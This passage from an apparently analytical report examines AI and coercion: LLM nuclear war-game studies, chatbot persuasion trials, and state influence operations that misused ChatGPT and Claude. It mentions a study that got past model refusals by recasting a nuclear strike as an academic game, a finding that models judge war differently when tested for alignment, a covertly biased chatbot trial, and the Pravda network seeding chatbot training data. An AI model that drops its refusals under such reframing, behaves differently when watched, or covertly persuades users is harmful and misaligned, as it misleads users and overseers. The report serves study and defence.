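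No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 7 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's rules are a simpler explanation. A model that conceded while its rival pressed on lost territory, and losing enough territory lost the game. C was therefore very large in the rule for when a target yields. H was small, since a side hit by a nuclear strike mainly lost some of its forces, and q was high, because the rival gained by pressing on after a concession. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement could be better than fighting for both. Talk may achieve more in other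 settings. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) let models send each other one short, non-binding message per round, including in a game where they represented nations in a continuing relationship, and found that this made their dealings more stable.

### Deadlines and mutual credibility

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Whoever held more territory at the deadline would win, but half of these twelve games ended in an outright victory well before then. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

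| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games that had one. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

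Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenario narratives. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another, about regime survival, that they must consider all options. The minerals scenario contained no such language, but GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons there, so the wording probably does not explain the whole change.

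These deadlines also differ from the time limit in an ultimatum, which a target can meet by complying, because a losing side in the games could not avoid defeat by giving in. The result is therefore a warning about ultimatums that a target expects to end in its permanent defeat whatever it does.

Payne also reports a "credibility trap", in which two sides that believe each other's threats escalate faster instead of holding back. His evidence is the three games in which models played themselves. Claude's game against itself turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended by turn 7. GPT-5.2 was just as credible to itself, yet its game lasted all 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Gemini, whose signals were the least reliable, turned nuclear on the first turn. Payne argues that the effect of credibility depends on what a state is believed to be ready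 to do. GPT-5.2 was credible mainly about its own restraint, and its opponents took advantage. That is plausible, but three games with conflicting results cannot show that mutual credibility is dangerous.

### How much the set-up decides

Critics object that Payne's rules and prompts produced his results. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the random accidents could only make actions more extreme. In two of the three games that ended in all-out nuclear war, an accident had turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into the final attack. The essay also criticises the headlines. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, but no model chose nuclear strikes in more than 11 percent of its actions.

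Payne responds to the related objection that the Cold War flavour of the scenarios steered the models. Payne points out that each model played both countries, and that the three behaved very differently under the same instructions. This shows that the models differ, but not that they would behave the same way under different rules.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. Each answer was a single choice, not a move in a game. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but the models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent of answers.

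*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports the opposite result from a harsher test. Each model advised a country in the last round of a contest against a rival without nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or morality. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. For four of the nine models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the model launched with an English prompt, followed in brackets by the percentage with a Japanese one.

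| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 (43) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 (90) | 93 (17) | 40 (0) |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 53 (13) |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 (100) | 100 (93) | 100 (97) |

When Sonnet was winning, merely telling it to do all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. In Payne's games, it rarely used nuclear weapons when there was no deadline and always used them when there was one. It almost never chose them in the study by Jensen and colleagues, but nearly always fired on the defenceless rival in Touchent's. A model's readiness to use nuclear weapons therefore seems to depend heavily on what it is asked. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that a model's judgements about war can also change when researchers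 are testing whether it behaves as its developers intend.

### AI advisers in a crisis

No government is known to let a model decide on nuclear use, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes it. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will stay in control, though Schwartz and Horowitz do not think Russia, one of the seven, has made such a pledge. But a model can still affect a crisis by shaping the assessments and options that a leader sees. *What is Human in Judgment* notes that the United States is already using AI to speed up targeting in its war against Iran. The objection to these simulations that models do not fear war matters less when the model is an adviser, because a real AI adviser would not fear war either.

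A government could use these simulations to find out where an AI adviser is likely to fail. One problem is inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who consulted a model once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice.

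The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but an intelligence agency using such a model to simulate a rival's deliberations would not know how much of it was an artifact of training.

An adviser would also have to judge whether a threat is genuine. Payne's models usually forecast their rivals' moves closely, but they did worst when the stakes were highest. In a game about regime survival, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. An adviser that infers a rival's resolve from its past behaviour may be least reliable when the rival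 is running out of time.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and caused similar errors. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Models also interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate. A government relying on such a model for advice could mistake a stray drone for a show of resolve, and might not be advised to explain its own accidents.

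When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to the options for a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation instead. If officials ask an AI adviser only to choose between listed options, it may never mention the bargain that would end the crisis.

Researchers know little about whether leaders would follow such advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but their donations did not differ. A donation is very different from a war, and a leader under time pressure might lean on advice more. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025)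 proposes a better test, in which human players face a crisis in an experimental war game with AI decision support.

### What the games reveal about human leaders

Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between models provide data about models and not about the people who would fight a war. They think the models' aggression is unsurprising because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war once it has started. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to deter others, while their private doubts rarely appear in training data. If this is right, the models have learned more about how states talk about coercion than about how leaders respond to it.

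Payne accepts that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He adds that the evidence about humans is limited too, since the restraint of the past 80 years may have lasted only because no crisis put enough pressure on it. That is a reason for caution about human leaders, but it does not make the models a good substitute for them. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the Cuban crisis, while none of Payne's models made any. His 27 percent figure is not comparable to the success rates of real military threats, though the numbers may look close, because it counts rivals that used less force for one turn, which is not the same as meeting a demand.

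Supporters of these simulations make the more modest claim that AI can map the ways a crisis might unfold without predicting which will happen. Leo Keay argues this in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI. He ran hundreds of simulations of specific conflicts, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the campaign, not when their survival was at stake, and the use usually stayed limited. Keay reports that he reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the material he gave the model included lessons from war games, so its output may partly repeat what human players had already taught him.

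## Experiments on AI persuasion

Persuasion trials, unlike crisis simulations, can show how real people respond to AI. Researchers randomly assign thousands of volunteers either to talk to a chatbot that argues for a political position or to do something unrelated, and then compare the two groups' opinions. The results matter for coercion because a government can give in more easily when its public does not mind.

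### How far a conversation moves opinion

The largest trial is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion 11.8 points further than the control condition. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

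A trial that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 was closer to a real election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase lasted a month. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*). In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was over ten points.

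The gap between these results suggests that people are harder to persuade when they have already made up their minds. A coercing state could demand an uninhabited island that most citizens may never have thought about, or a province that they probably have firm views about giving up.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference.

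| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, the same size but trained differently afterwards | 3.5 |
| Second AI model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

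Picking the best draft raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A state therefore does not need the most advanced AI to run a persuasive chatbot. Tailoring messages to the individual made little difference, although many people fear it most. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

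Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But more claims often meant less accuracy. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o was accurate in only 62 percent of its claims when researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78 percent with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points and get almost 30 percent of its claims wrong.

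The errors themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that accuracy did matter. Their models could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it, but were much worse at strengthening it when told to give only accurate information. The two results are compatible if there is plenty of true material for an ordinary policy argument but little for a conspiracy theory. A coercing state could probably use facts to argue that an alliance is expensive or that a war would be hard to win, but it would need lies to convince people that their own government had staged an attack.

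### Newer models and lasting effects

Chatbots in early 2025 were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, according to Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Newer models were more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Telling the chatbots to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11.

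*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI's own methods did not significantly improve their results. But the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to their message length and speed. Its main strength was volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

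Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A state that wanted to weaken a public's resistance before a crisis would need to know roughly when the crisis was coming, or keep the conversations going.

AI can also get people to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants who talked to an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The petitions included one on nuclear disarmament. The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the petition. This suggests that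 a coercing state may find it easier to mobilise citizens who already favour a concession than to convert those who oppose it. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the experiments did not test whether AI could get people to demonstrate.

### From a trial to a campaign

Participants in a trial are paid to give the AI their attention. A state running an influence operation has to find people, get them to talk, and avoid exposure while doing so. The effect on the whole public is therefore the effect on those who converse, multiplied by the share of the public who do. If a conversation moves people by 5 points and 1 percent of voters have one, the shift is

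5 × 0.01 = 0.05 points

In an electorate of 40 million, 400,000 conversations would change 20,000 votes. If those voters all switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by 40,000 votes, or 0.1 points, which could decide only an extremely close election. If the conversations all took place in districts with a tenth of the voters, they would reach 10 percent of voters there and shift each candidate's share in those districts by 0.5 points. But if the campaign took place a month before the vote and only 40 percent of the effect lasted, the shift would be 0.2 points.

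The 1 percent figure is realistic. Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 percent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would change about 57,000 votes. At the prices they paid, this would cost roughly 4 million dollars, which most states could afford. A foreign government would have more trouble keeping the campaign secret, because it would be paying more than a million people to discuss politics.

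The same study estimates that persuading one voter costs 48 to 74 dollars with a chatbot and 100 dollars with conventional advertising. This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that chatbots would work as well in real life as in the trial, but that advertisements would be only 1 percent as effective. The median expert consulted for the study expected 14 percent for advertisements, which would reduce the cost to about 7 dollars per voter.

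A state that controlled a chatbot people already used would not need to find an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly persuade its users in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a purpose-built chatbot. For eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot quietly argued against some users' views on it. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

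The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a ballot question, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign's effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had chosen a topic that would come up often and added prompts to encourage conversations about the economy, yet 40 percent of the targeted users never saw an argument. Those who saw one moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, probably because the arguments were brief mentions in conversations about something else. Even so, users of the altered chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

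Such a chatbot would probably have even fewer chances to persuade users about foreign policy. The war in Iran came up in 0.7 percent of conversations, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems. A crisis that threatened the users' own country would presumably come up more often.

Even a small effect could add up across a popular chatbot's users. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). If every chatbot they use had the 1-point effect, the public as a whole would shift by about 0.5 points, ten times as much as in the example above. But a state would have to control or secretly alter every major chatbot to do this, and Velez and colleagues point out that independent audits could detect the change in answers. The trial also paid participants to have at least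 ten conversations a week, more than many people would have otherwise.

### What a coercer gains

Persuasion is not itself a threat, so it helps a coercer only by changing how the target weighs a threat made by other means. Its most direct effect is on C, the cost of giving in, because a concession does a government less political damage if its voters accept it. Persuasion can also make the threatened harm seem more likely or worse, and it could lower q by convincing citizens that the coercer would leave them alone after a concession.

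Suppose the harm a government expects from giving in, C, is 10, and half of that comes from the anger of the 60 percent of voters who oppose a concession. If an operation reduces that share by 0.05 percentage points, C falls to about 9.996. A reduction of 5 points would lower C to about 9.6. These figures are invented, but they suggest that persuasion on the scale of the trials would change a government's decision only if it was already close to yielding. It might matter more where a narrow vote settles the issue, as in a referendum or a parliament with a majority of one.

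None of these trials measured whether AI reduces people's willingness to resist a foreign threat. The nearest evidence is *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which found that the country participants thought a model came from did not affect how persuasive it was. Participants moved towards the AI's position on both political and non-political topics, though more slowly on political ones. This suggests that people would not discount a model for being foreign, but they may be warier of one from a country that is threatening them.

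The threat may also undo the persuasion, as the backlash among Britons in the nuclear survey experiments suggests. A coercer therefore has reason to persuade people before making a threat, although the persuasive effect then has time to fade.

### Will the effects grow?

There is some evidence that AI will become more persuasive as it improves. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were more persuasive. Chatbots went from matching campaign advertisements to beating them within about a year. In a test by Velez and colleagues, a single conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for the older DeepSeek V3.2. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) sees a clear upward trend in such studies. A state could also train a model specifically to persuade, as researchers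 did with some success in the 2025 trials.

But there are reasons to expect a limit to how persuasive AI can become. Among the models that companies had trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. In the debater study, the AI's effect rose by about 4 points when it went from 12 claims per conversation to 37, and persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. On that pattern, gaining another 4 points would take about 114 claims, more than most people would read in a short conversation. Tadepalli also finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside studies, although political campaigns and intelligence agencies already have the technology. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful covert operation would be hard to observe and campaigns have only recently started using the technology. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now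 powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns as still experimenting with AI text messages in autumn 2026.

Reach probably matters more than persuasive skill. If an AI talks with 1 percent of voters and moves them by 5 points on average, the overall shift is 0.05 points. Doubling the effect to 10 points raises the shift to 0.1, while reaching 10 percent of voters with the original effect raises it to 0.5. More capable AI may therefore help a state most by finding an audience and holding its attention, for example if AI agents kept up friendly contact with thousands of people for months. The trials here recruited their participants, so they cannot show how well AI would find and keep an audience.

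## Documented influence operations that used AI

A state running a covert campaign has to find its own audience, unlike researchers, who can pay people to talk to a chatbot. Most of the evidence on how states do this comes from AI companies, which look for misuse of their models, ban the accounts responsible and publish what they learn. Operatives often use chatbots for office work as well as propaganda, so the companies sometimes see plans and internal reports that outsiders normally wouldn't.

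### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister later that month. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan had six parts:

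- post and amplify negative comments about her
- attack her stance on immigration, partly through emails to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents
- stir up discontent over the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- direct anger at American tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, minus the part about Inner Mongolia. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report claimed that the operators had approached Japanese influencers and launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators then found the hashtag on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, next to cartoons linking Takaichi to the far right. Many of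 the accounts were created in late October. Because the hashtag was rare, these posts are good evidence that the user was describing a real operation.

Almost nobody saw the campaign. By 28 November, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. Posts on X typically drew no reaction, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. These figures may leave out the campaign's more successful posts, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

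The Takaichi campaign was a small part of what the user called "cyber special operations". One draft report mentioned 300 operators in the user's province, and others referred to similar teams elsewhere. The user described over 100 tactics and thousands of accounts, many fake, on more than 300 foreign platforms. The teams used AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, and write content. They mainly ran models on their own computers, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

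OpenAI could not confirm the staffing figures or the choice of models. An official writing for superiors has reason to exaggerate, so the admissions of failure are probably more reliable than the claims of success. The user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (0.3 percent) had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

### What determines reach

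The same OpenAI report includes a case that resembles a natural experiment. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of the account's following probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text. Six tweets are a small sample, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a more than 2,000-fold gap in views.

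OpenAI (2025) examined a TikTok channel belonging to the Russian operation Stop News, which used an AI newsreader. The channel had about 1,900 followers, but its 56 videos drew between 87 and 63,300 views each. TikTok recommends videos to people who do not follow the channel, so a small operation can occasionally reach a large audience there by luck. Still, in both cases AI made the content cheaper to produce but did not provide an audience. The persuasion trials suggested that reach matters more than persuasive skill, and here reach came from the accounts and the platforms.

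### Fake institutes and journalists

The operations that spread most widely did so through news outlets. In a campaign that OpenAI calls "No Bell", a user probably based in Russia generated articles that appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said this would antagonise President Trump's team.

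OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate front, the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an expert community in Israel and publishes a "sovereignty index" that favours Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One piece on migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The people behind the campaign's ChatGPT accounts used the chatbot only for social media posts, logos and summaries. OpenAI's models did not generate the website's text.

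The institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as affiliates. None of them had heard of it, according to Brandt in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute has denied the allegations, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not establish their relationship to the operators in Russia.

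OpenAI disclosed the most successful case so far on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Russian operatives ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) adds that they impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events useful for propaganda against Ukraine. The centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after the centre's invented leader, Mia Clark.

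The operatives used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). One recording had Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, which circulated during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

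OpenAI exposed an Iranian campaign on the same day. The campaign placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists in roughly a dozen outlets, and many of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Most of the added reach came from fake research institutes and planted stories, which are old techniques.

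### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution in Washington. The scale has six categories, based on how far a campaign spreads:

1. It stays on one platform, within one community.
2. It reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
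5. Prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The table shows how OpenAI rated some recent operations. The one in the first row consisted of two small Chinese campaigns about American technology.

| Operation | What AI was used for | Furthest spread | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and tariffs (China) | Comments, cartoons and work reports | Little or no engagement on X | 1 |
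| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3, low end |
| Rybar (Russia) | Posts in several languages | Over 150,000 views for one tweet | 3, top end |
| "No Bell" (Russia) | Articles and posts | African news sites | 4, low end |
| Fake journalists (Iran) | Editing articles and pitching them | Nearly 100 published articles | 4 |
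| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Forged documents, audio scripts and internal reports | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most operations OpenAI tracks rate a 1 or 2. The two operations from October are the first OpenAI has presented as high-impact.

The scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether people believe it. A government may deny a rumour that few citizens believed, and a large news site may carry an article that hardly anyone reads. The scale is also a poor measure of intimidation. A message meant to frighten one exile into silence needs only one reader, so it would rate a 1 even if it worked.

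### The European count

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels (EEAS, 2026). AI played a part in 147 of them, or 27 percent, up from 41 in 2024.

Operators almost certainly used AI more in 2025, but the 259 percent rise in recorded cases may partly reflect better detection. For example, if AI use rose by half, from 120 incidents in 2024 to 180 in 2025, and analysts recognised it in a third of the 2024 cases and four-fifths of the 2025 cases, they would have counted 40 and 144, close to the published figures. Analysts may also have missed more AI-written text as models improved, because good AI text is hard to distinguish from human writing, and this would bias the count in the other direction. EEAS warns that its sample is selective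 and omits some regions and languages. It found 88 percent of its material on X, partly because data is easier to obtain from X than from other platforms.

EEAS attributed 29 percent of the incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China. The other 65 percent remain unattributed, though they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. A state that hides its role can deny responsibility, but it is then harder for it to attach a demand to the campaign.

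Much of the AI material was poor. Storm-1516, a Russian operation that clones voices and impersonates Western news outlets, produced videos that EEAS thought an average viewer could easily recognise as fake, and few people engaged with them. Its operators seem to have preferred quantity to quality. Influence operations often focused on elections. EEAS recorded 94 incidents aimed at Moldova, which held a parliamentary election in 2025, and saw similar networks and tactics emerging in Armenia before its June 2026 vote. It also warned that eight EU countries with upcoming elections, including Hungary and Sweden, might be targeted in the same way.

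### Writing for chatbots

EEAS suspects the Pravda network, which it calls Portal Kombat, of trying to influence the data on which companies train language models, a practice known as LLM grooming. The network consists of nearly 300 sites posing as news outlets. They published 6.3 million articles in 2025, repeating 115 false claims, according to *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026).

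In April 2026, Marchl and colleagues at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the free version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude on ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods. They asked about each one twice, once in a neutral question and once in a question that assumed the claim was true. Claude repeated the falsehood in 3 of 20 answers, each time citing Russian state media or the Pravda network. With so few answers, the true rate of repetition could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. In seven earlier audits, Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 4 percent of answers.

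The audit is also weak evidence that anyone has corrupted training data. Claude had web access, so it could have found the network's sites through a search. Marc Faddoul of the Paris group AI Forensics told NewsGuard that even articles exposing the network may help it, because their links can push its sites up the search rankings. A company can block a site from its search results, but removing a false claim that a model learned in training is probably harder.

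Like Russia, Israel appears to be trying to influence chatbots' answers. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which an American advertising firm runs with Israeli money. The institute published more than 100 articles in under a month, apparently to make those answers more favourable to Israel.

Planting claims this way could help a coercer more than posting on social media does. In the eight-week trial of a secretly biased chatbot, the bias had little effect partly because the chosen topic rarely came up. People who ask a chatbot whether a threatened blockade would work have raised the topic themselves, and they may trust its answer more than an anonymous post. A coercer would have to plant its claims before the crisis, while the chatbot could still find little other material on the topic.

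### Which operations were coercive

Most of these operations were propaganda. The fake recordings in Ecuador and Bolivia damaged Ukraine's reputation and spread alarm, but neither government was told what it could do to make them stop.

The campaign against Takaichi comes a little closer to coercion, because it punished a politician for something she had said. Such punishment can deter others from saying the same thing if they notice it and guess the reason. In November, accounts using a version of the same hashtag also attacked her for suggesting that Japan could offer military help if China invaded Taiwan. China's position on Taiwan is well known, so a politician could have worked out the demand without being told. But a video with four views does almost no harm, and a threat to make more would do little to frighten a prime minister.

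Chinese harassment of critics abroad is the clearest coercion in these cases, although the targets are individuals, not states. According to the status reports that OpenAI saw, operatives posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law, and forged documents from an American county court to try to get a social media account removed. Other reports described a website with personal information about more than 20 dissidents, pressure on critics' families, and a fake obituary for the activist Jie Lijian. EEAS calls such efforts transnational information suppression and says they aim to make people censor themselves.

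The demand to stop criticising the Chinese government is easy to understand, and the threat is credible because the harassment has usually already begun. Assurance may be less of a problem than it is between states, since an exile who falls silent gives the harassers less reason to continue. The user reported that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI could not verify this, and three targets the user named were still active on X at the end of November 2025. But people who have given up are the least likely to come forward and confirm it.

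AI's part in the harassment is harder to establish. Claims of Jie's death spread in August 2023, before either of the Chinese models named in the reports existed. The user did mention AI-generated screenshots used as false evidence in complaints to platforms. AI probably contributes more by finding and profiling targets. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes misuse that Anthropic discovered. A Chinese religious affairs intelligence office had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office and an AI assistant, producing thousands of investigations a month. Iranian actors used Claude to build a browser extension that collected users' identities from social networks. When investigating a critic takes days of staff time, a state will tend to focus on prominent ones. If that time falls far enough, it could threaten people with only a few hundred followers,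 who have less protection and less access to the press.

Influence campaigns come closest to coercion between states when they accompany other pressure. EEAS reports that drone incursions and sabotage in countries such as Poland, Romania and Estonia came with Russian information campaigns designed to shape how the public saw these incidents and to test responses. Such a campaign could make the physical danger seem greater (a higher H) or make a government's support for Ukraine seem less worthwhile (a lower C). But Russia hides its role in much of this activity, so the target has to guess what would make it stop.

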